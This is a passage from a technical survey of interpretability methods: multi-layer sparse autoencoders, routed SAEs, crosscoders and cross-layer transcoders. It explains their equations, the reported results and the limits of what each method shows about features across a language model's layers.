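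Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", most were active at only one layer. A latent can be active at different layers for different tokens.

To quantify this, the team turned each latent's activity into a probability distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the strength of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

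$$P(L = \ell \mid T = t,\, J = j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. One can also pool the distributions over all tokens on which the latent is active, or over all latents as well. Because variances are naturally larger in models with more layers, the team compared models by two ratios:

$$R_{\mathrm{pooled}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

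$R_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ is high if, over many tokens, the average latent is spread across the layers almost as widely as all latents together. $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ is the share of that spread that remains for a single token.

Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The variance for each token is 0. Pooled over both tokens, the mean layer is 6 and the variance is $\frac{1}{2}(3^2 + 3^2) = 9$, so this latent's $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ is 0%. If the latent were equally active at all layers from 3 to 9 on both tokens, both variances would be 4 and $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ would be 100%. The team had expected something closer to this second case.

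The measured $R_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ was between 54 and 88% and broadly increased with model size. $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ was on the order of 1 to 10%. The pooled variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[L \mid J, T] \mid J)\big]$$

The first part is the spread within a token, and the second is how much the latent's average layer varies between tokens. At least 90% of the pooled variance therefore comes from differences between tokens.

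According to the paper's abstract, the pooled variance is about two orders of magnitude larger than the variance for a single token. This fits only the lower end of the $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ range, since 1% means a factor of 100 and 10% means a factor of 10.

A low $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ also doesn't mean that a latent is active at exactly one layer. If activity is spread evenly over a 24-layer model, the total variance is about 48. With an $R_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ of 70% and an $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ of 5%, the average variance for a single token is about 1.7, as it would be if latents were typically active at four or five consecutive layers. The average could also be 1.7 if most latents were active at one layer and a few were spread widely. The evidence that most are active at only one layer comes from plots of the single prompt.

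$R_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ depends on how far apart a latent's active layers are, so it doesn't measure persistence either. A latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a layer variance of 6.25, while one active at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a layer variance of 0.67. The team also counted the layers at which each latent was active and calculated the entropy of the pooled distributions. With more latents in the dictionary, $R_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ rose, but the layer count and the entropy fell.

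### Correcting for changed directions

If latents switch off because feature directions change between layers, converting all layers to a common format should keep the latents active across more layers. The Bristol team tried this with the tuned lens, which uses a trained linear map to bring each layer's stream closer to the final layer's format. They applied the map before the encoder and inverted it after the decoder.

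$R_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ fell to between 37 and 41%, so latents became more specific to particular depths. $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ generally rose, but this is weak evidence that latents persist longer, because its denominator, the pooled variance, had shrunk. If the pooled variance halves and the variance within tokens stays the same, $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ doubles. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* concludes that the findings stay qualitatively the same.

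The tuned lens had a mixed effect on reconstruction. In Pythia-160M, the loss was slightly lower with the reconstruction than with the original activations, by 0.080. But in all three models tested, the tuned lens made the output probabilities differ more from the original model's, raising the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 31 to 68%. The lower loss therefore doesn't show that the SAE preserved more of what the model computes.

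The experiment is also a limited test of drift. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, so its training does little to align features that contribute little to that prediction. A map fitted to the activations themselves, like Oskin's rotations between neighbouring layers, would test the explanation more directly.

### Why a latent switches off

The paper's explanation for the short-lived latents is mainly drift, perhaps along with the growing size of later writes. Drift is large enough to matter. If a feature turns by the 29 degrees per layer that Oskin measured, and each turn goes into a new dimension, its cosine with its original direction falls to 0.51 after five layers.

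A feature could still change direction across layers even though the dictionary has few near-copies. Suppose a feature turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ over several layers. Two perpendicular latents are enough to describe it. Both are active halfway through the turn, at $(0.71, 0.71)$, and only the second is active at the end. In the plots, this looks like one feature ending and another beginning.

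The model may also really replace features from one layer to the next. Early layers mostly represent the token itself, while later layers represent more of the context that attention has brought in from other positions. If a concept depends on this context, the model may need more layers to compute it for some tokens than for others. That would explain why the same latent can appear at different depths.

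Finally, the TopK rule can switch off a latent whose feature hasn't changed. Suppose $k = 2$ and the encoder values at one layer are 3, 2 and 1, so the first two latents are active. If the next block writes a new feature with a value of 2.5, the rule keeps the values 3 and 2.5 and sets the latent with a value of 2 to zero, although its feature is as strong as before. This becomes more likely as the stream grows and dilutes older features.

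If competition were the main cause, latents should persist across more layers when $k$ is larger. The entropy rose with $k$, and so did the number of active layers, up to a point. But both measures pool many tokens, so they don't show whether latents stayed active across more layers for any single token. Comparing $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ at different values of $k$, or looking at the encoder values before TopK is applied, would be more informative.

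Newer evidence suggests that replacement explains only part of the change. In Pythia-1.4B, the affine maps of Poduval and colleagues predict a large share of the stream's variance from activations six layers earlier. Much of the stream's content is therefore still related to its earlier content, even if it no longer activates the same latents. This may not hold for smaller features.

### Letting a router choose the layer

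Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also share one dictionary across layers, but read only one layer at a time. Their method, RouteSAE, starts from Yun's observation that different features peak at different depths. A small router adds up the activations $x_i$ of the available layers and calculates a probability for each layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{\mathrm{router}} \sum_i x_i\Big), \qquad i^{*} = \arg\max_i\, p_i, \qquad x_{\mathrm{route}} = p_{i^{*}}\, x_{i^{*}}$$

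A TopK SAE then reconstructs $x_{\mathrm{route}}$. Multiplying the activation by its probability lets training adjust the router together with the SAE. With three layers and probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the SAE receives 0.7 times the second layer's activation and nothing from the other two.

The team trained RouteSAE on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over about 100 million tokens, using layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. They compared it with SAEs trained only on layer 11. With 64 active latents, the number of interpretable features was 22.5% higher for RouteSAE, and its interpretability score, based on GPT-4o's ratings of the features, was 22.3% higher. Replacing the original activation with RouteSAE's reconstruction also changed the model's output less.

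The count of interpretable features measures how strongly and how often latents are active, not whether a person can understand them. A latent counted if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts. A control that replaced the learned router with random choices sometimes found even more such latents, although its count fell faster as the number of active latents per token increased. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from reading several layers, whether or not the choice of layer is learned. The replacement test gives better evidence for the router, because random routing did worse there than both RouteSAE and the ordinary TopK SAE.

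The training objective also doesn't reward the router for finding the layer where a feature is strongest. It minimises the squared error of the scaled activation, so the router can lower the loss by picking a layer that is easy to reconstruct or by giving the layer it picks a smaller probability. If $p_{i^{*}}$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the same relative error adds only a quarter as much to the loss. Shi and colleagues interpret the probabilities as the likelihood that activation peaks at a given layer, but the loss doesn't directly train them to mean that.

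The router chooses one layer for all the features of an input. If a word's literal meaning is clearest at layer 5 and its role in the sentence at layer 10, the SAE can read only one of these layers, so the method can't show whether a latent would have been active at both. The same limit applies to ScopeSAE, where most of the latents examined drew on a single layer for all the tokens that activated them most. A latent may well have one preferred layer for its strongest examples and appear at others when only weakly active, which would explain the apparent conflict with the Bristol team's finding that a latent's layer varies between tokens.

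## Crosscoders and features with a direction for each layer

A dictionary with one direction per latent stops matching a feature when the feature's direction changes between layers. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the crosscoder, which also uses one dictionary for all layers but gives each latent a separate direction at every layer. They published it as a preliminary research note and asked readers to treat the findings like results presented at a lab meeting.

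### One strength, many directions

For each token, a crosscoder takes in the residual-stream vectors $x^l$ of all layers at once. Each layer has its own encoder, and the sum of the encoders' outputs gives every latent a single strength. Each layer's decoder then rebuilds that layer's vector from the same strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l} + \sum_i z_i\, v_i^{l}$$

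Here $v_i^l$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $l$. Suppose a feature lies along $(1, 0)$ at one layer and along $(0, 1)$ at the next, with strength 2 at both. A latent with encoder weights $(0.5, 0)$ at the first layer and $(0, 0.5)$ at the second receives 1 from each, so its strength is 2. With decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it reconstructs the activations at both layers exactly. A multi-layer SAE would need two latents for this.

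Because a crosscoder latent has only one strength per token, its contributions to different layers always have the same ratio. If its decoder vector has length 1 at layer 3 and length 0.5 at layer 9, it adds half as much to layer 9 as to layer 3 on every token. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* found that the layers at which a latent is active vary between tokens, and a crosscoder latent can't represent this variation. The paper also suggests that encoding all layers together may not make sense, since attention can greatly change what a token's vector represents between the early and late layers.

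### Charging for each layer

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \big\|x^l - \hat{x}^l\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \big\|v_i^l\big\|$$

The penalty includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise shrink all the strengths and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate. This would almost eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Lindsey's team also scaled each layer's activations separately before training so that each layer contributes comparably to the loss.

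The alternative to summing the lengths is to join a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and charge for its length:

$$\sum_l \|v_i^l\| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\sum_l \|v_i^l\|^2}$$

For a latent with length 1 at each of four layers, the sum is 4 and the joint length is 2. For a latent with length 1 at a single layer, both are 1. Using one latent for four layers therefore incurs the same penalty as using four separate latents under the sum, but half the penalty under the joint length. If a latent has length 1 at one layer, adding a vector of length 0.1 at another raises the sum to 1.1 but the joint length only to about 1.005. Penalizing the sum pushes such small vectors towards zero, which makes it easier to tell at which layers a latent matters.

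Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. The joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents, so they consider it better when neither layer-specific latents nor comparison with SAEs is important.

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models instead of several layers. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalising the sum of the lengths then produces latents specific to one model, while penalising the joint length does not. They also report a bias towards shared latents. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent for one model, and training favours it when the dictionary is too small for all the features.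 If the same happens with layers, a small dictionary will contain too many latents that span many layers.

The penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a shared latent look specific. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language varies over time, warns that this can happen when the penalty shrinks a latent's decoder vectors unevenly. The study therefore tests whether the direction of each apparently specific latent also helps to explain activations in the other conditions. Inferring a latent's range of layers from the lengths of its decoder vectors would require a similar check.

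### Which layers a latent may use

The basic crosscoder is acausal. A latent's strength can depend on layer 17 even when the latent rebuilds layer 2, although the model computes layer 2 first. This does no harm in a description of the activations, but it makes the latents unsuitable for tracing causes. Other versions restrict what a latent may read and rebuild:

| Version | Reads from | Rebuilds |
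|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Local | A window of $K$ layers | The same $K$ layers |

Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* release, part of its collection for the Gemma 3 models, includes weakly causal crosscoders that cover four layers of the residual stream. Researchers mainly use the strictly causal version, the cross-layer transcoder, to trace how a model computes its output. In two open cross-layer transcoders that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines, latents that don't resemble a single MLP neuron generally have over 80% of their decoder norm in later layers.

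### Features that several layers compute together

Lindsey and colleagues had two reasons for wanting latents that span layers. One was a conjecture about how models compute features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes between storing features in superposition and computing them in superposition. The residual stream stores features that the model has already computed. When an MLP computes features in superposition, it computes more features than it has neurons, so the average neuron must help compute many of them. Lindsey's team suggested that the neurons that compute one feature may also be spread over several layers, and called this cross-layer superposition.

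It seems odd at first that layers which run one after another could share a single step of a computation. But let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be what two successive blocks add to the stream. After both blocks, the stream is

$$x^2 = x^0 + F_1(x^0) + F_2\big(x^0 + F_1(x^0)\big)$$

If the second block hardly responds to what the first one wrote, this is approximately

$$x^2 \approx x^0 + F_1(x^0) + F_2(x^0)$$

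Both blocks then work on the same input, like two halves of one wider block. Lindsey and colleagues describe the layers as almost parallel branches, with an extra connection that lets the earlier one influence the later one. A model with 18 layers that needs only three steps for some computation could spread each step over several layers. Most models still work fairly well when researchers swap neighbouring layers in the middle or run several of them in parallel, so the approximation can't be badly wrong there.

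For example, suppose each of two layers has one neuron. The first neuron is active for features A and C, the second for B and C, and A and B never occur together. C is therefore present exactly when both neurons are active. A dictionary trained on the two layers together can represent A as $(1, 0)$, B as $(0, 1)$ and C as $(1, 1)$. Separate dictionaries for the two layers can't distinguish C from the other two features, because each is trained on only one neuron.

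A feature can persist over many layers without several layers having computed it together, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes persistence from joint computation. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* defines cross-layer superposition more loosely, as a few latents at several layers that are active together and encode one concept. That definition would also cover a single persistent feature for which each layer's SAE has its own latent. Theorists have derived limits on how many features can be in superposition within one layer, given its number of dimensions or neurons, but the survey found no published limit of this kind for several layers.

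### From 13 latents to three

The other reason for using crosscoders was to remove duplicates. In Lindsey's hypothetical model, where two MLPs combine features 1 and 2 into feature 3, separate SAEs at five layers need $5 + 5 + 3 = 13$ latents for the three features.

A causal graph of these latents has 14 arrows. Ten show only that a feature continues to the next layer. The other four show features 1 and 2 contributing to feature 3 at each of the two layers that compute it. An ideal crosscoder has three latents, and its graph needs only two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

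The smaller graph no longer shows that two MLPs compute feature 3, so it hides the example's cross-layer superposition. An acausal crosscoder also doesn't justify the two arrows, since its latent for feature 1 may read from the last layer, where feature 3 already exists. To justify such arrows, Lindsey and colleagues recommend latents that read from one layer and write to later ones. They acknowledge that each step from neurons to SAE latents to crosscoders moves the description further from the literal model.

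### Comparison with 18 SAEs

Lindsey's team tested whether real models contain this kind of redundancy by training an acausal crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and comparing it with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same penalty coefficient for both and chose the best number of latents for each compute budget. A fair comparison is difficult because each crosscoder latent has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 latents in total.

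With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. The researchers conclude that the layers contain a lot of linearly correlated content, which one latent can cover at several layers. The SAEs did better when compute was held equal, and at large budgets crosscoders needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

The loss penalizes a latent separately for each layer, so it mostly measures how well the dictionary describes one layer at a time. Lindsey and colleagues also compared how many active latents each method needed to describe the whole model, adding up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. The crosscoder needed far fewer. Some of this advantage comes from the way latents are counted, because a feature present at every layer counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder, although the crosscoder latent still contains 18 decoder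 vectors. Grouping similar SAE latents after training could in principle give the same reduction, but they expect this to be difficult because training SAEs involves so much chance.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found similar reconstruction results in open models. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. In all four models, the crosscoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than SAEs trained on single layers. In Gemma, the crosscoder explained 78% of the variance and the SAEs 87%. Eight SAEs of the same width as the crosscoder have eight times as many latents in total, so this is closest to Lindsey's comparison at equal compute.

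Restricting the layers that a latent may use didn't make crosscoders much more efficient. Lindsey's team varied the window of the local version from one layer to all 18, and the loss changed fairly steadily across that range, so no window size was a clearly better compromise. To reach the same loss, weakly causal crosscoders needed slightly more compute than SAEs and slightly less than acausal crosscoders. They also needed three to four times as many latents as acausal crosscoders. The team used a simple implementation and thinks a more efficient one might let weakly causal crosscoders use less compute than SAEs.

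### Range and drift of the latents

The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer shows how much the latent matters there. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these lengths across the layers for 50 random latents, scaling each latent's maximum to 1. Most latents peak at one layer and decline on both sides. The decline is more often gradual than abrupt, and many latents have substantial decoder vectors at most or even all layers.

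These vectors also change direction from layer to layer. If residual connections just copied a feature forward, its direction would be the same at every later layer. In the team's sample of 36 latents, directions were much more stable than chance but drifted substantially, even across layers where the decoder vectors remained long. Some latents kept almost the same direction wherever they were strong, some changed direction about as quickly as they weakened, and others stayed strong throughout the model while their direction changed rapidly. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't simply copy these features forward through its residual connections.

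Barez and colleagues cite crosscoders as evidence that models represent certain features consistently across layers instead of recomputing them at each one. This interpretation fits the latents whose directions are stable across layers, but not the many whose directions drift. An acausal crosscoder also can't show whether the model carried a feature forward or recomputed it, because training favors a latent that is active on the right tokens in both cases.

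### Before and after an MLP

The MLPs may be one source of the drift. To study what they do to features, Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder on the stream just before an MLP and on the vector that the MLP writes. The encoders read only the stream, while the decoders reconstructed both. For each latent, the team calculated what share of the combined length of its two decoder vectors came from the vector for the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only in the stream, only in the MLP's output, or in both.

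The latents found only in the output are presumably features that the MLP has just computed. To trace where such a feature comes from, one can take the dot product of its encoder vector with the decoder vector of each latent in the stream, and multiply the result by that latent's strength. The new latents were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one was active on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its inputs were latents for individual words of this kind.

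Lindsey and colleagues compared the two directions of each latent present in both places. The directions were only weakly similar on average, and the similarity varied greatly between latents. The team therefore suspects that MLPs relay many features along a new direction without changing them non-linearly. Each relay turns the feature's measured direction in the stream, so several in succession would produce drift like that of the crosscoder latents. This account also fits Oskin's finding that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input.

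However, a latent that is present in both places doesn't prove that the MLP relayed a feature. An MLP might write a vector for "France" whenever it reads one for "Paris". The two vectors would then occur on the same tokens, so one latent could reconstruct both, even though the MLP recalled a fact instead of passing a feature on.

### What gradual profiles show

If several layers compute a feature together, each adds a part of it, so the feature's latent should strengthen gradually across layers. Many latents do, but Lindsey and colleagues say only that this pattern is consistent with cross-layer superposition, because amplification would look the same. The 2026 survey on superposition repeats this caution.

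Dilution may also explain the decline after the peak. Because the team scaled each layer's activations separately, a vector that stays the same while the residual stream grows will appear to shrink.

A gradual rise in decoder length across layers can result from averaging over tokens. Suppose a feature appears abruptly, at layer 5 on half of the tokens and at layer 10 on the rest, and the latent has strength 1 on all of them. From layer 5 to layer 9, the decoder vector with the smallest squared error is the average over these tokens, which has half the feature's full length. The profile then shows a gradual build-up that doesn't happen on any token. This may well happen in practice, since the latents of multi-layer SAEs were typically active at different layers on different tokens. A latent can also have long decoder vectors at layers before its feature appears. If a latent for French cities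 is active mainly on a few names, its early decoder vectors can reconstruct what the embeddings of those names have in common.

Removing the first layer's contribution to a feature could show whether the two layers compute the feature jointly or the second amplifies the first. If the second layer still writes its own contribution, the two work in parallel. If that contribution disappears too, the second layer was amplifying what it read. Lindsey and colleagues call for an analysis of the underlying circuits.

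### Which layers the encoder depends on

Demou and colleagues also compared where crosscoder latents write with where they read. For each latent, they computed two scores:

$$c^{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\sum_l \|v^l\|}{\max_l \|v^l\|}, \qquad c^{\mathrm{func}} = \frac{\sum_l S^l}{\max_l S^l}$$

$S^l$ is the average relative change in the latent's strength from zeroing layer $l$ in the crosscoder's input. With eight layers, both scores range from 1 (only one layer matters) to 8 (all layers matter equally). In Pythia-410M, the average score was above 7 for the decoder vectors but only about 2 for the dependence on the input. A latent would have a second score of about 1.8, for example, if zeroing one layer reduced its strength by 90% and zeroing any of the other seven reduced it by 10%.

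Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span layers. The broad decoder profiles confirm Lindsey's observation in an open model, and the second score shows that these profiles are weak evidence of which layers the encoder uses. But a low second score doesn't show that a feature is confined to one or two layers. If the residual stream carries a feature through all eight layers, reading it at one of them is enough to detect it, and a weakly causal crosscoder is designed to detect features this way. Even a feature that several layers compute together is complete in the stream after the last of them. The score would be more informative for a crosscoder trained on the separate outputs of the MLPs.

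To make latents depend on more layers, the researchers changed the crosscoder in two ways. In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent's vectors at different layers are independent parameters. The new version, which they call an fmxcoder, builds entry $j$ of latent $i$'s encoder vector at layer $l$ from three small matrices:

$$E_{j,i,l} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\,B_i\,C_l\big)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All latents share the matrices $C_l$, so each latent's vectors at different layers can no longer vary independently. The decoder has the same structure. The second change sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer.

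The dependence score roughly doubled when the team combined both changes, but not when it used the shared matrices alone. The researchers tested how useful the latents are by using them to identify properties of texts, such as topic, language or sentiment. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
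|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder without masking was best at identifying properties of texts in every model, although masking is needed to make latents depend on more layers. The gain therefore seems to come from the shared matrices rather than from dependence on more layers. With masking, latents that depended on many layers included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, while those that depended on a single layer responded to digits or closing brackets. The comparison uses one training run per model and variant.

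### How latents combine

The simple graph with three latents also assumes that a few latents and the connections between them can explain a model's computation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests how far individual latents account for what MLP neurons do. A neuron applies its activation function to the sum of what all active latents contribute to its input, so each latent's effect on the output depends on the others. If three latents contribute 3, $-2.5$ and $-1$ to a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 0, whereas the largest contribution alone would give 3.

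The study trained an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 latents on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the largest contribution to a neuron made up only 30% of the total size of all contributions to it. When the researchers kept only this contribution for every neuron and token in the second layer, they retained 10% of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction had preserved.

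Penalizing every contribution except the largest raised the largest one's average share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In one crosscoder with this penalty, the largest contribution alone retained 63% of the performance. Stronger penalties raised the share further but did harm that the reconstruction error didn't fully reflect. At a share of 80%, the error was only 20% higher, but the full reconstruction in the second layer preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as it had without the penalty.

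The study's larger aim was to turn a crosscoder into a short mathematical proof that a model performs well, on the principle that a better understanding of the model allows a shorter proof. The study obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but the errors were too large to give one for the whole model. The trade-off between reconstruction error and concentration on one latent was similar in larger TinyStories and Pythia models. However, the measure covers only MLPs and does not yet include interactions through attention and normalisation.

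## Cross-layer transcoders and whether they show the real computation

A crosscoder describes activations at several layers, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one layer to the next. Tracing those steps requires latents that replace the model's computation. A transcoder replaces one MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces all of a model's MLPs together.

### Replacing one MLP

An SAE latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own activation function. How strongly it does so depends on which neurons are active, and that depends on the rest of the text. Researchers can measure the effect for a particular input, but they can't read a general rule from the weights.

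Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided the neurons by training a wide, sparse network to predict the MLP's output from its input:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

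The equations for $z$ and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ are those of an SAE, and only the target differs.

Latents at different layers then have virtual weights between them, as neurons do. If latent $i$ has decoder vector $v_i$ and latent $j$ at a later layer has encoder vector $w_j$, then $i$ directly contributes $z_i\,(v_i \cdot w_j)$ to the input of $j$ at the same token, and only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The same calculation works with a token embedding in place of $v_i$. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the tokens with the highest products included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the weights alone suggested that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

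Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents.

### Writing to all later layers

If every layer has its own transcoder, a feature that ten MLPs reinforce in turn needs ten latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore let each latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of all later layers. A latent at layer $k$ reads the residual stream there, and the prediction for the MLP at layer $l$ adds up what the latents at layers 1 to $l$ write to it:

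$$z^{k} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{k}\,x^{k}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z^{k}$$

Training minimises the error at all layers plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \big\|\hat{y}^{\,l} - y^{l}\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|v_i^{k}\|\,z_i^{k}\big)$$

Here $y^l$ is the MLP's actual output, $v_i^k$ is the vector made by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, a strongly active latent receives only a slightly larger penalty than a moderately active one.

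The team trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

In a model with $n$ layers, the extra decoders give a CLT roughly $n/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, so it takes more compute to train. Ameisen's team nevertheless found that CLTs did at least as well with the same training compute, because they needed far fewer latents.

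### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of the outputs of all MLPs and keeps the original attention blocks. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Errors build up in the replacement model because an inaccurate output at one layer gives later layers an input unlike those the CLT was trained on.

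To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the exact reconstruction error to the replacement model at every layer and token, and held the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it does not show whether the two models reach the output by the same steps.

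Fixing attention and normalisation also makes every direct connection between latents linear. If $s$ is a latent at layer $l_s$ and $t$ a latent at a later layer $l_t$, the contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l = l_s}^{l_t - 1} w_t \cdot \big(J_l\, v_s^{\,l}\big)$$

where $v_s^l$ is what $s$ writes to layer $l$ per unit of strength, and $J_l$ is the matrix by which the residual connection and attention carry that vector to the place where $t$ reads. Take two latents at the same token and ignore attention and normalisation, so that $J_l$ changes nothing. If $s$ writes $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(0.5, 0)$ at layer 2, and $t$ reads along $(2, 0)$ at layer 3, a strength of 2 gives a contribution of $2 \times (2 + 1) = 6$.

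An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the likely output tokens, and the reconstruction errors. Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. The research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, arrows lead from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's first letter, and from those latents to the output.

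Reconstruction errors have no incoming arrows, so the graph can't be traced back beyond them. When Ameisen's team gave Haiku an obfuscated request for malware, almost every node on the obfuscated words was an error, so the graph didn't show what led to the refusal. The graph also leaves out why attention heads attend where they do. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not the induction step, in which a head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

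### Why the graphs are shorter

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven successive latents for Copenhagen. The CLT represented them all with latents at layer 1. Such chains may be common because a feature has to be amplified repeatedly to keep its share of the residual stream as the stream grows. If one layer's transcoder lacks the right latent, the chain breaks and nothing before the break can be traced.

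In one pair of graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths help raise the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt without passing through an error. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. The two had nearly equal completeness scores on that prompt, 0.80 and 0.78, which measure how much of each important node's input doesn't come from errors.

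These figures come from single examples, but the two measures differ because losses compound over steps. If 80% of the influence avoids errors at each step, 64% is left after two steps and 41% after four. A method that removes steps will therefore raise the replacement score even if it explains each remaining step no better. The higher score is an improvement only if the removed steps were redundant.

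A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph may leave out steps that the original model performs. In the Copenhagen graph from per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains no such exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful there.

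### Testing a graph on the original model

The team tested its graphs by changing latents' contributions in the original model. In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one route works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate largely intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. When the team suppressed the latents for a second number ending in 9, the model answered 91.

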